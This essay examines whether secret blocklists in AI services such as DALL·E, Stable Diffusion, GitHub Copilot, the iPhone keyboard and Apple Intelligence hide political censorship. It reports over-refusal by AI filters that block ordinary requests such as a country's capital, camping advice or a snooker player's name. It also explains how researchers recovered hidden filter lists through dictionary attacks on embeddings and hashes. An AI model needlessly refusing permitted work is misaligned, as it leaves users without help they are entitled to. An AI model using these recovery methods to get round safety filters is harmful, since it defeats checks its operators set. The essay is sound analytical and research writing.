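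A model's explanation for a refusal is a poor substitute for a written rule. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models gave inconsistent reasons for refusing similar content. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, while GPT-5 did so in 5.2%.

Providers can still argue that fair notice requires a clear rule, not the whole list. Someone who knows that Lantern blocks sexual content doesn't need to see "naked" on a list to know what to avoid. This argument works for any entry that a reader could have predicted from the category, but not for "general strike", which few people would expect to find under "election deception". Fairness therefore gives Lantern the most reason to publish its surprising entries.

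Unfortunately, blocking an innocent-looking code word for illegal material would also surprise users. If a restaurant has the same name, the owner who asks for a menu design deserves an explanation as much as the union organizer does. A private notice and a chance to appeal would help the owner without revealing the word to everyone else. Criminals who used the word would get the notice too, but the block would already be a strong hint that the word is on the list.

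## The case that secrecy can hide political censorship

Hiding a list of blocked swear words is unfair to the people it affects, but it would be much worse if the list also covered strikes or opposition leaders. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2022 that OpenAI's secrecy about the concepts DALL·E blocked had raised concerns about political censorship. Their only cited source is a Twitter post from that September by Emad Mostaque, then head of OpenAI's rival Stability AI. They don't quote the post or say what it alleged, so their sentence is evidence only that a competitor had complained, not that anyone had found a political term on the list.

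### Mostaque's accusation

In January 2023, Mostaque told Smith (2023), in *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*, that OpenAI had "banned all Ukrainians" from using its image generator. He went further in a November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), saying that OpenAI had banned both Ukrainians and Ukrainian content from DALL·E for six months, and added, "Why? Because nobody knows."

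Banning users in a country is different from banning pictures of it, and OpenAI did give a reason for banning users. It told Smith that conditions in some countries made it difficult or impossible to offer its products there. Sundries' *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Ukraine in order ‘not to violate the sanctions’* reports that OpenAI wrote to Ukraine's digital ministry about its chatbot. According to a deputy minister, the company had to exclude Crimea and the occupied parts of Luhansk and Donetsk because of sanctions, and could not distinguish users there from users elsewhere in Ukraine.

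In the forum thread *Ukraine prohibited as a keyword*, a user outside the sanctioned areas reported that the content filter had blocked the word "Ukraine", which sanctions don't explain. The user guessed that the filter associated the country with war. If so, the block was political, but not necessarily political censorship.

Mostaque had money at stake, since a customer who distrusted OpenAI was a possible customer for his company, Stability AI. The company gave Stable Diffusion away but charged businesses that wanted to use it on a larger scale, and it raised $101 million in October 2022. That month, he called Stable Diffusion "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression" on The New York Times' podcast episode *Generative AI is Here. Who Should Control It?* (2022). In imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, he summed up his view of censorship as "if it's legal, then it should be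 allowed".

Stability AI did not live up to this, since the filter that came with Stable Diffusion also had hidden concepts. Fortune (2022) reported in November that a new version of Stable Diffusion made it harder to generate celebrities and sexual images, and that users were accusing Stability AI of censorship too. Mostaque could still be right about OpenAI, but he was a competitor, so the charge needs better evidence than his word.

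### The argument

The general argument doesn't depend on Mostaque. It has four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot read the list.
2. Providers face political and commercial pressure over what their models produce.
3. A generic refusal looks the same whatever caused it.
4. People resist censorship less when they can't see it.

If all four claims are true, a provider could block political content through a secret list, would sometimes have a reason to, and might get away with it for a long time.

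The list of blocked concepts is unreadable on most closed services, but this is less clear for released software. Rando and colleagues warned that hidden concepts "could be repurposed for censorship". Stable Diffusion's filter, for example, stored each of its 17 main concepts as an embedding, which is a row of numbers. If a later version had added an eighteenth for "protest banner", anyone comparing the two versions would have seen one more row. They could have used a dictionary attack to find out what it meant, but only if their dictionary included something close to "protest banner". On a closed service, they wouldn't have known that the list had grown.

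AI companies also face plenty of political pressure, from several directions. In 2025 the Republican congressman Jim Jordan asked them for any correspondence showing that the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded" with them to censor their products, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). His request doesn't prove that this happened, but a company that receives such a letter may also conclude that it should avoid annoying Jordan's party.

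Stability AI had felt similar pressure in 2022. Mostaque complained in the Q&A that Congresswoman Anna Eshoo wanted the government to treat its technology as "dual-use", a label for products with both civilian and military uses. He said such risks were one reason for delaying the next model. Eshoo's main concern was violent and sexual images, but a company trying to calm politicians has a reason to block anything that might upset them, including pictures of them.

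A provider that wants to sell in a country with strict speech laws may have to block what the government dislikes. Stas in Ops (2026), a blog summarizing a report by the news site Semafor, describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 were preparing for the United Arab Emirates, with content limits that reflect the monarchy's political line.

### What a refusal reveals

In 2022 and 2023, DALL·E 2 refused very different requests with the same message, "It looks like this request may not follow our content policy." The Intercept (2023) received it after requesting "abortion pills". A writer for the Mozilla Foundation received it after asking for DALL·E 2's feelings about environmental degradation, and could only guess which part of the policy the request had broken. When The Intercept tried Midjourney, a rival service, the message was more specific: "The word 'abortion'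 is banned." A user can learn from this that a list exists and that "abortion" is on it, but not why Midjourney banned the word.

A generic error message can hide a political motive or lead people to suspect one that doesn't exist. 404 Media found that Microsoft's image generator refused "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius", even in the prompt "Julius Caesar petting a cat", but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" on their own. These blocks were arguably political, since both men were heads of state, but a clumsy rule about the full names of famous people is a much more likely cause than a wish at Microsoft to suppress Roman rulers. If the same rule had blocked a living opposition leader, many users would have suspected censorship, and nothing in the error message would have changed their minds.

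People can also suspect censorship when an AI tool hasn't refused a request. In April 2026, users of the design service Canva discovered that an AI tool was replacing the word "Palestine" in their designs with "Ukraine". OECD's *Canva AI Tool Replaces 'Palestine' with 'Ukraine' in User Designs, Prompting Apology* (2026) records that users accused the company of censorship and bias, and that Canva apologized and fixed the tool. The tool did not change "Gaza", though someone censoring references to Palestinians would presumably have targeted both words and chosen a less conspicuous replacement. The OECD entry treats the episode as a malfunction, but users had no way to check that.

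### Do people resist censorship they can see?

The claim that hidden censorship meets less resistance comes mostly from research on China. The best-known study is William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts's *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). In September 2014, during the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people on the mainland had been using for ordinary pictures. Hobbs and Roberts found that the block led millions to get virtual private networks, which get around the national firewall. This also let them reach sites that the government had blocked years earlier. Many joined Twitter and Facebook, and people who had shown little interest in politics began to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and follow Chinese activists.

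Nobody was randomly assigned to lose Instagram, so this was not a strict experiment, but the timing of the block still makes the paper's explanation convincing. However, these users saw that the government was blocking something and, at the same time, lost a service they used every day. The loss may have mattered more. Someone who asks Lantern, the imaginary chatbot, about general strikes for the first time doesn't lose a habit when it refuses.

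Roberts's book *Censored* (2018) comes closer to isolating the effect of noticing censorship. Roberts compared pairs of users on the Chinese social network Weibo who had written nearly identical posts, only one of which the censors had removed. The users who lost a post kept writing about the subject and complained more about censorship.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers temporarily encouraged students to visit these sites, for instance with quizzes about the news, the students kept reading them after the encouragement stopped, and their political views changed. This is good evidence that censorship can last without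 much resistance when people don't know what they are missing and have no particular reason to look for it.

For *Normalization of Censorship*, Tony Zirui Yang ran survey experiments in China in which some people saw only examples of censored political content, while others saw a mixture of political and harmless non-political content. Those who saw the mixture objected less to the censorship. A generative model's blocklist is usually such a mixture. If Lantern blocked "general strike" along with 200 sexual terms, even users who learned about the entry might object to it less than if it were the only term blocked.

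The premise is plausible, but it conflates hiding a block with hiding the reason for it. Reframing hides both. A secret blocklist that causes refusals hides only the reason, and users who are refused often complain. In *Ukranian City Names Blocked but Not Russian*, a resident of Odessa, Texas, who had wanted a painting of a local sunset tried a few other city names and within minutes accused OpenAI of either an ethical violation or an error. The user in this case became suspicious even though the list was secret, but the secrecy prevented anyone from settling the matter.

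These findings are also hard to apply to chatbots. Chinese citizens who ran into the firewall knew who had built it and had grounds to blame the government. A chatbot user who notices a block may blame the company, a regulator, activists or a bug, and can often open another chatbot. This makes organized protest less likely but also makes the censorship less effective.

### Possibility and evidence

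The obvious objection is that the argument shows only that political censorship is possible. Lantern's secret list could contain almost anything, and being unable to rule out political entries is not grounds for accusing the company of adding them. Pressure on a company doesn't prove that it gave in. To show that censorship is happening, critics need an actual entry, a document or a pattern of blocks that is hard to explain in any other way.

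Critics can fairly reply that secrecy keeps them from getting evidence, so the lack of evidence counts less against their claim than it otherwise would. It still counts somewhat, because secret lists can leak, as Facebook's list of dangerous organizations did, and users of image generators constantly try odd prompts. If a popular chatbot refused every question about an opposition party, people would notice within hours. The entries that could stay hidden are the ones few people type, such as the name of a local journalist or an obscure protest slogan. This narrows the concern considerably but does not remove it for people like the journalist.

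Another objection is that providers often announce their political limits, which suggests they are not trying to hide them. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) includes a case study of OpenAI's enforcement in July 2022, when a DALL·E 2 warning did not identify what was wrong with a prompt. However, OpenAI's published policy listed eleven forbidden categories, including "political", which covered politicians, ballot boxes and protests. A user whose picture of a protest failed could have found a likely reason there. Midjourney's founder openly discussed blocking pictures of Xi Jinping. If the second-hand account is right, the Emirati version of ChatGPT would tell users when a request breaks local law.

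These examples are strong evidence against the claim that providers always conceal political blocks. But a published category can cover very different lists, as with Lantern's "election deception", and a provider could even cite a rule against all "political content" while blocking only one party's slogans. Announced limits are reassuring only to the extent that someone can check whether the provider applies them evenly.

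Older kinds of filter offer better evidence than this, because outsiders managed to read or reconstruct their lists.

### Cyber Patrol

In the 1990s, American parents, schools and libraries began to buy programs that stopped children from opening certain websites. The makers treated their lists of blocked sites as trade secrets and encrypted them. Critics suspected, sometimes correctly, that the lists went well beyond pornography. One program, CYBERsitter, blocked the site of the National Organization for Women, a feminist group. In December 1996 it also blocked Peacefire, a site run by a student who had criticized it.

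In March 2000 two programmers, Eddy Jansson in Sweden and Matthew Skala in Canada, published *The Breaking of Cyber Patrol 4*, which explained how to decrypt the blocklist of another popular program. They also released software to decrypt the list and commented on excerpts from it. The toy company Mattel, which then owned Cyber Patrol, sued them within days for copyright infringement, and a federal court in Boston ordered them to stop distributing their work. They settled by giving Mattel their rights to the work.

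The case made it look risky to read a blocklist even on one's own computer. A new US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, was about to make it riskier by forbidding people to break digital locks on copyrighted works. But the law lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years, and in October 2000 one of the first two covered lists of websites blocked by filtering software. The Copyright Office accepted that people needed to see the lists to criticize them and had no other way to get them. The Librarian renewed the exemption in a narrower form in 2003. It lapsed in 2006, after its supporters offered only their old evidence.

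The exemption is a useful precedent for critics of secret AI filters, because US officials accepted that outsiders have a legitimate interest in reading a private company's blocklist. But it would help only with a list stored on the user's own machine, since no copyright exemption gives anyone access to a provider's server. In 2024 the Copyright Office considered a new exemption for research into generative AI, including research into bias, and recommended against it. It reasoned that the main obstacle for researchers was that companies could suspend their accounts, which the new exemption would not have changed.

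The web filters show that secret commercial blocklists can include political sites and even sites run by the maker's critics. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in generative AI. An entry in Cyber Patrol was a web address, so anyone who decrypted it could open the site and judge whether it belonged there. To judge an entry such as "recount" in Lantern's list, someone who decrypted it would also need to know the blocking threshold and which requests the entry stopped.

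### Finland's police list

A list can also start with a purpose that almost everyone supports. A Finnish law that took effect at the beginning of 2007 allowed the police to keep a secret list of foreign websites containing child sexual abuse images. Internet providers used the list to block the sites. Matti Nikki, a Finnish programmer and activist, doubted its accuracy. Nikki found more than a thousand of the blocked addresses by testing, published them, and argued that most of the sites contained legal pornography. In February 2008 the police put Nikki's own site on the list.

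The police had a reason to block Nikki's page that was unrelated to his criticism of them. The page consisted partly of links to the sites they were trying to block, and some of those sites contained abuse images, so a reader who wanted such images could have used it as a directory. Finland's Supreme Administrative Court accepted the police's position in 2013. But the page was also the main public evidence that the police were making mistakes, and blocking it made that evidence harder for Finns to see.

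Whether this was political censorship depends on what the police intended. If they were concerned only about the links, it was a political block with a protective motive, but it was censorship if they also wanted to be rid of an embarrassing critic. Publishing the list would not have settled the question, because a web address doesn't show why it was blocked. The same limit applies to AI filters. "Recount" on Lantern's list would look the same whether an employee had added it to stop a hoax or to please a governor.

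In one respect, such an entry is harder to find when the list belongs to a generative model. Nikki had every reason to notice the block because he owned the site, but if a chatbot's answers leave out the idea of a recount, no particular person is hurt enough to investigate. Nikki could also take the police to court because the Finnish list belonged to the state, while a private provider's customer usually can't take the provider to court over its list.

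### Apple's engraving filter

The closest precedent is Apple's filter for the short messages it engraves on products such as iPads. Apple's website checks each message before accepting the order. *Engrave Danger* (2021), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tested this filter in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan, Canada and the United States. The list was on Apple's servers, so the researchers could not read it. Instead, they submitted 505,902 words and phrases, most of which Chinese apps were known to censor, and recorded the ones that Apple rejected. When the filter rejected a long phrase, their program cut characters from each end until the phrase was accepted, which revealed the exact keyword responsible.

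The researchers recovered 1,105 rules. In mainland China, Apple blocked 458 political keywords, including the Chinese words for "politics" and "human rights" and the names of dissidents and newspapers. It also blocked 174 of them in Hong Kong, including "freedom of the press" and the name of the artist Ai Weiwei. It blocked 29 of them in Taiwan, where Chinese law doesn't apply and no local law required the blocking. The researchers found no political keywords in Japan, Canada or the United States.

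Apple's error message was a generic refusal. A customer who typed "8964", a reference to the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 4, 1989, got a cheerful suggestion to try initials, lucky numbers or a favorite emoji. Customers in every region who typed "poo" got the same suggestion in their own language.

Apple seems to have added many of the entries to its list without considering them. They included the address of a South Korean singer's fan site that had been offline since 2005, insults aimed at the staff of an online game, and the names of ten people surnamed Zhang, most of them of no obvious political importance. Citizen Lab found the same entries on lists used by Chinese companies, within long runs of keywords that Apple blocked almost without exception. It compared the chance of 50 shared keywords in a row being a coincidence to that of rolling 50 sixes in a row, which is about 1.24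 × 10⁻³⁹. The comparison exaggerates, because two lists of sensitive words will naturally share whole topics, but it is still hard to see why Apple would have independently added a defunct fan site.

Every Chinese-language rule in Taiwan was also in force in Hong Kong, and every one in Hong Kong was also in force on the mainland. Some of the rules in Taiwan blocked words in simplified characters, which Apple doesn't engrave there anyway. Copying is the likeliest explanation here too: someone started with the mainland list, removed some entries for Hong Kong and more for Taiwan, and missed some. If so, the rule against "Falun Gong", the name of a religious group banned on the mainland, began as political censorship and reached Taiwan through carelessness, but it still stopped customers there from engraving the name.

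Apple replied to the researchers on August 17, 2021, the day before they published. Its chief privacy officer, Jane Horvath, wrote that the company rejects engravings that are vulgar, culturally insensitive, likely to incite violence, or illegal under local law. She said regional teams decided what to block, largely by hand and without the involvement of any government agency or other third party, and that the process sometimes led to mistakes. Her account may be true, and it explains the untidy list better than a plot would. But it doesn't explain the copied entries, since a team choosing words by hand is unlikely to have chosen the fan site. *Engrave Condition* (2022), Citizen Lab's follow-up, found that Apple had dropped the political keywords in Taiwan but still blocked political content in Hong Kong.

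The study is better at finding political blocks than at ruling them out, because its test words came mostly from Chinese censorship lists and it could have missed an unusual English entry. Even the full list would not have revealed everything. A Hong Kong customer known as Mr. Chen ordered an engraving that read "liberate HKERS", which passed the automatic check. According to Chen, an Apple employee then phoned to say that the "higher-ups did not approve", and would not put that in an email.

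Of the three precedents, this one is the most relevant to generative AI, because an AI company can run the same kind of filter, with a list of words on its own server and a vague error message. The company can copy that list from another product or country just as easily. The precedent applies less to a service that relies on a trained classifier, which has no entries to copy, although a developer could carry over the same mistakes by reusing someone else's training examples. Apple also had an unusually strong reason to be careful in China, which provided nearly a fifth of its revenue. A provider that doesn't operate there has much less reason to block Ai Weiwei, but it could still block his name by copying a list that nobody has checked.

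## Blocklists recovered from software on users' machines

A blocklist is easier to study when it is inside software that people install. Anyone can copy the file and test guesses against it for as long as they like without the company noticing. Apple kept the list for its engraving filter on its servers, so Citizen Lab had to submit half a million phrases to learn what the filter blocked.

Outsiders have recovered blocklists from an image generator, a programming assistant, the iPhone's keyboard and Apple's AI features. The image generator's list stayed secret for less than two months, and the keyboard's for about six years. Most entries were sexual or offensive, but every list except the image generator's also had some political ones.

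### Stable Diffusion's image filter

The filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 checks the finished picture, not the prompt. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and phrases into embeddings of 768 numbers, so the filter can compare a picture directly with a phrase. The software contained the embeddings of 17 blocked concepts but not their names.

The filter calculates the cosine similarity between each new picture and each of the 17 concepts. If any score is above that concept's threshold, the user gets a black rectangle and a warning about potential "NSFW" (not safe for work) content. The thresholds that Rando and colleagues list range from 0.18 for "sexual" to 0.22. They are low because CLIP rarely gives a picture and a phrase a high score, even when the phrase describes the picture well.

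Three other "special care" concepts stand for children. Resembling one of these isn't enough to get a picture blocked, but it makes the filter lower the thresholds for the other 17 concepts by 0.01. That is a large change, since the highest and lowest thresholds are only 0.04 apart.

Suppose the model draws two beach scenes, one of adults sunbathing and one of a father and toddler building a sandcastle. Both score 0.185 against "nude", whose threshold is 0.19, and neither comes close to the other 16 concepts. The threshold for "young child" is 0.22.

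| Picture | Score for "young child" | Adjustment | Calculation for "nude" | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults sunbathing | 0.12 | 0 | 0.185 − 0.19 + 0 = −0.005 | Shown |
| Father and toddler | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005 | Blocked |

The sandcastle picture is a false positive, but the rule that caused it is sensible because a filter should be stricter when a child is in the picture.

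An appendix to Rando and colleagues' paper states this rule backwards. Its outline of the program sets the adjustment to 0 when a picture matches a special care concept and to 0.01 when it doesn't, which would block the sunbathers and show the toddler. The paper's main text states the rule correctly, and a copy of the filter's code on Hugging Face confirms that the adjustment starts at 0 and becomes 0.01 after a match. If careful researchers who had the code could make this mistake, an ordinary developer would have needed proper documentation.

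Rando and colleagues used a dictionary attack to recover the names of the concepts. They guessed that the entries were short English phrases, so they built a dictionary from the 10,000 most common English words, public lists of obscene words and body parts, and the names of large Reddit forums. They ran every word through CLIP and checked whether its embedding had a similarity of 1 with any of the stored embeddings. This took about a minute on one graphics card, which they noted anyone could rent for less than a dollar.

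Embeddings are easier to attack than hashes because a near miss shows that a guess is close. The dictionary contained only single words, so it could not match "explicit content" directly, but the individual words scored high enough for the researchers to guess the phrase.

Researchers recovered 15 of the 17 main concepts exactly, along with two of the three special care concepts. Their best guesses for the rest had similarities of 0.93 to 0.95. A plain list found later in LAION's repository confirmed the exact matches and corrected the guesses. The correct entry for "small girl" was "little girl", a minor difference. But the correct entry for "naked person", a guess with a similarity of 0.93, was specifically about children. A guess that close can get the subject right and still miss the entry's purpose. With a political list, a similar error might confuse "riot" with "protest".

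All 17 concepts were sexual, and none was political. They were general words for sex and nudity, names of body parts, and labels that websites put on adult material, such as "18+" and "uncensored". The file had room for exactly 17 main concepts and the researchers identified all of them, which is strong evidence that the list did not also contain a political term such as "protest". LAION's list has five special care concepts, but the filter uses only three, and the reason is unclear.

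The filter still treated Donald Trump differently from everyone else the researchers tried. They asked for "a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool wearing a swimsuit" 15 times, and the filter blocked eight of the pictures, although none was explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, the actress Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked nothing. The paper doesn't give the number of Biden pictures. If there were also 15, and the filter was equally likely to block pictures of either man, the chance that all eight blocked pictures would be of Trump is about 1 in 900.

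Every blocked example in the paper was too close to "nsfw", and some were also close to "18+" and "uncensored". CLIP had evidently learned to place pictures of Trump near these labels. The paper doesn't explain why, but CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so crude jokes that people posted about him may have contributed. The filter also blocked some abstract images with no recognizable body in them. Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, decided not to use the filter to evaluate image safety because of its high false positive rate.

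The list therefore showed that Stable Diffusion's developers had not added political entries. But nobody could have told from its 17 sexual terms that the filter would be more likely to block a picture of Trump in swimming trunks than one of another president. Rando and colleagues found this by generating pictures, and they needed the list to understand the result.

### GitHub Copilot's word list

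Copilot, a programming assistant from Microsoft's GitHub, suggests code as a programmer types. In 2021, when Copilot first became available as a preview, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it came with a list of 1,170 hashed words. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list stopped Copilot from responding to input or generating output that contained offensive terms. The list also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

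Because the entries were single words, hashing gave them little protection against a dictionary attack.

The political entries would have interfered with ordinary work. Copilot might stop helping a programmer who reached "Israel" while typing out a menu of countries, or one who reached "liberal" while writing a program to count votes by party. Both could still type the word themselves, so neither would lose access to any political information.

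Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries looked intended more to avoid embarrassment than to shield users from offensive text. He also thought companies fear going viral because their AI misbehaved. He doubted that regulation was behind the list, though he said GitHub might have wanted to avoid being regulated, and he did not rule out altruism.

This is an outsider's reading, but it fits the entries well. A model trained on whatever code people have put online could complete a sentence about Israel or Palestine with something vile, and blocking both words is an easy way to prevent that. If GitHub blocked them because the subject was politically awkward, this was political censorship, but a very mild form of it, because the block applied to both sides of the conflict.

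"Communist", "liberal" and "socialist" are three words selected for a university news article from a list of 1,170. They could suggest a tilt against the left, but only the whole list would show whether their opposites were there too.

In a later GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a user reported that Copilot stopped making suggestions in files that contained "gender" or "sex". The user filed this as a bug because the behavior was "unexpected and undocumented", and guessed that GitHub was embarrassed by what a model trained on biased data might write about gender. Someone who worked in fashion replied that age and gender were essential to their data and "entirely apolitical", and blamed "an American bias". Others wrote that the problem persisted.

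The thread is evidence of how Copilot behaved, but not of what was on its list at the time, because nobody in it had decoded a new copy. It does show how the secrecy could waste programmers' time. A programmer whose assistant stops making suggestions halfway through a file will naturally suspect the internet connection or their own settings, and could spend an afternoon checking them. One line in the documentation would have prevented that, and it is hard to see how anyone could have misused the information that Copilot doesn't complete code about gender.

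### The iPhone keyboard

The longest of the recovered lists comes from the iPhone's keyboard, which predicts the next word as people type and lets them enter a word by sliding a finger across the letters. In September 2026 Derik Kauffman, an independent researcher, noticed that this swipe typing had trouble entering "white man" but not "black man". Using the AI coding tools Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, he traced the problem to a list hidden in the phone's operating system, iOS. He decoded what he could of the list and published it on the website Swipeblocked.

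The keyboard never suggests a phrase on the list and usually won't produce one from a swipe. People can still type anything letter by letter. The English list in iOS 27.0 has 4,513 phrases, and there are lists for 27 other languages and scripts. Kauffman conservatively estimates that the lists contain about 100,000 words and phrases, not counting Chinese characters.

There is very good evidence that the list is real. *Apple's predictive text restrictions include political terms*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes how Reuters tried a small sample of the phrases on an iPhone. All were either hard to swipe or missing from the suggestions. "United Ireland" often came out as "United Iceland", and "Sleepy Joe", Trump's nickname for Biden, as "Sleepy hope". Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, recovered the list independently and reported a near-perfect match with Kauffman's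 version.

*Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing (2026)* explains that the phone stores a 32-bit hash, or fingerprint, of each excluded phrase instead of its text. The phone checks these fingerprints for the two to six words that a suggestion would complete. To recover the phrases, Kauffman generated many likely ones and looked for their fingerprints in Apple's file.

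Such short fingerprints sometimes match by accident. There are about 4.3 billion possible values, so a random phrase has roughly a one in 950,000 chance of matching one of 4,513 entries. Testing 100 million random phrases would produce about 105 false matches. Kauffman found 176 meaningless strings that match the English list by coincidence, and the iPhone blocks them, although Apple cannot have intended this.

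A single strange entry is weaker evidence of intent than a group of related ones. The list includes "Tamil homeland" as well as "Tamil" followed by "militant", "rebel" and "separatist", and such a group would not appear by accident. But Meduza's *Apple blocked swipe-typing for 100,000 words and phrases* (2026) found "Putin drove out" among the 637 Russian entries and could not work out what it meant. Someone at Apple may have added it for a reason, or it may be a coincidence.

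The recovered lists are also incomplete. *Full list* omits entries that Kauffman could not decode or spell, and calls the lists a lower bound. Unlike the 17 concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter, they can therefore prove that Apple blocks a phrase, but not that it blocks nothing on a given subject.

Most of the phrases are vulgar or offensive, or concern drugs, sex or violence. The political ones vary from one language to another:

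| Language | Phrase, in English | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | "Tibetan independence", "Kashmir dispute" | Territorial disputes |
| English | "dictator Trump", "make America great again" | An insult to Trump and his slogan |
| Hindi | "Modi braggart", "Rahul is Pappu" | Insults to India's prime minister and his main opponent |
| French | "immigration too high" | Immigration |
| Hebrew | "occupied territories" | The Israeli-Palestinian conflict |
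| Russian | "Bolotnaya liberal", "embezzle the budget" | Anti-government protesters and corruption |
| Chinese | "June Fourth", "Liu Xiaobo" | The Tiananmen crackdown and a dissident |

Many of these entries come in pairs that block both sides of an issue. Apple blocks "left wing conspiracy" and "right wing conspiracy", and both "homosexuality is a sin" and "support gays". Other pairs are uneven. The keyboard lets users swipe "read smut" but not "read gay smut", and it blocks "Taiwan is country" but not "Taiwan is a country". Carelessness explains these uneven pairs better than a political plan does, since someone trying to censor the claim about Taiwan would have blocked the grammatical version.

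Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the Chinese lists. Neither "June Fourth" nor the name of Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in prison, is vulgar. The list for the simplified characters used on the mainland blocks the name of the Kuomintang, the Communist Party's old rival and now a major party in Taiwan, but not the name of the Communist Party. The list for the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong blocks both. Whoever chose these entries probably had Beijing's sensitivities in mind, as with Apple's engraving filter, though the lists don't show who added a phrase or why. The Chinese block is also weaker, because someone who spells out a listed word in Latin letters still gets the characters, and the keyboard only stops suggesting what might come next.

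Old versions of iOS show how the English list has changed. It had about 1,700 phrases in 2020. Apple added "dictator Trump" in iOS 16.1. It had blocked "President Trump" and "President Bush" in a 2022 update and did not remove them until iOS 26.3, so the keyboard would not suggest "President Trump" for part of his second term. The only addition in iOS 27.0 was "Zionist propaganda". If a company published only its current list, readers would not see this history, which is often the best clue to a motive.

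Apple did not comment on the list's size or on why it flagged political terms. It told Reuters that users can always type what they want and override a suggestion, and that it set up the keyboard to avoid suggestions that "might be inappropriate or offensive".

Commentators disagree about whether this amounts to censorship. Macworld's editor wrote that it does not, because users can always type a word letter by letter, and thought Apple was mainly worried about lawsuits and bad publicity. Kauffman called it "a very light-touch form of censorship" that matters because of Apple's scale. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could see a case for withholding inflammatory suggestions but thought users should know about the list and be able to adjust it.

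Macworld's editor is right that the harm to any one person is small, since typing "Tibetan independence" by hand takes a few seconds. But because the filter lets people type whatever they like, nobody needs to evade it, so the main argument for keeping the list secret, that publishing it would help attackers, doesn't apply. Apple could still argue that it didn't want to print thousands of slurs, but it could leave those out and publish the rest.

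The list stayed secret for about six years on a device that hundreds of millions of people carry. Meduza notes that people had complained on social media for years about phrases they couldn't swipe, but nobody had reported that there was a list. This is probably because the keyboard gives no error message, so a person who gets "United Iceland" assumes they swiped wrong. Kauffman published the list about two months after noticing the problem, and coding tools like the ones he used are now available to anyone.

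### Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of generative AI features for writing text, drawing pictures and suggesting email replies. The image filter instructions that Willison described in 2024 listed categories of unsafe content but no blocked words. In 2025 a public repository of decrypted filter files showed that Apple also had word lists.

In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, readers went through the files. PendingKetchup saw what looked like a filter for the image generator that covered a variety of slurs and insults. Another reader, tibpoe, found that the American filter for suggested email replies blocked "black americans", "white people" and "illegal immigrant". "Illegal immigrant" is also on the keyboard's list.

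The Danish version of the email filter blocked the same phrases in Danish. Tibpoe expected a Danish list to contain words that matter in Danish arguments, such as "migrant", and concluded that Apple only wanted to avoid attention from the American media. PendingKetchup also thought Apple was trying to prevent embarrassing headlines.

These are guesses by two forum users, but the translated entries are good evidence for a more modest claim. Apple seems to have written a list with one country's disputes in mind and then used it in another, much as it applied mainland Chinese entries in its engraving filter to Taiwan. The consequences in the Danish case are slight, since a user who wants to mention white people in an email reply only has to write it without help.

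PendingKetchup also suggested that other developers could copy the rules to protect their own systems against racist requests, and that readers could check the files for slurs Apple had missed.

The word lists are only part of Apple's filtering. Apple lets developers build apps on the model that runs on users' devices, and they soon complained about blocks they couldn't trace to a listed word. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone building a news reader reported that the model often refused to summarize political articles, even from mainstream outlets such as Politico. The only explanation was a vague message about guardrails, Apple's term for its safety checks.

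Another developer, using the third test version of the software, asked for the capital of France and got a guardrail error. Questions about other real countries also failed, but the model answered questions about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The developer assumed that the names of real countries had triggered a rule against political topics. By the fourth test version, the questions about real countries worked.

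Other reports in the same thread weaken the case that Apple was singling out politics, though the developer's guess is reasonable and the comparison with imaginary countries was a clever test. Developers also reported that the filter blocked advice on purifying water and pitching a tent, a title for a passage from a book, and news about anyone's death. One said that more than half of their camping prompts failed. A filter this sensitive will block a lot of political news too, because political news is full of conflict and death.

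An Apple employee apologized in the thread and wrote that the company was working to reduce false positives. The employee pointed developers to a more permissive setting for tasks such as summarizing news, and asked them to include their language and region in any report because "the guardrails are influenced by locale".

That remark means that two people can send the same request to the same model and get different results depending on their phone's region. The employee did not explain what varies. The difference may be harmless, such as loading the Danish list for Danish speakers, or some subjects may be blocked in some countries. The translated email filter suggests the first explanation, but one pair of lists is weak evidence.

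The problem remained in 2026. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer testing iOS 27 described an app that answers questions about snooker, a game similar to pool. Judd Trump is a leading professional player, but the request "Tell me about Judd Trump" failed as potentially sensitive or unsafe. The permissive setting fixed this for plain text, but not for structured answers, such as a player's profile card. The developer said that renaming the player was not a realistic solution.

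People outside Apple can't tell from this report whether "Trump" is an entry on a list or whether a trained classifier has learned to block the name. The second explanation is quite possible, because Stable Diffusion's filter blocked pictures of one person named Trump without having an entry for him. Apple could quickly correct a list entry by adding an exception for the snooker player, while a classifier would need new training examples.

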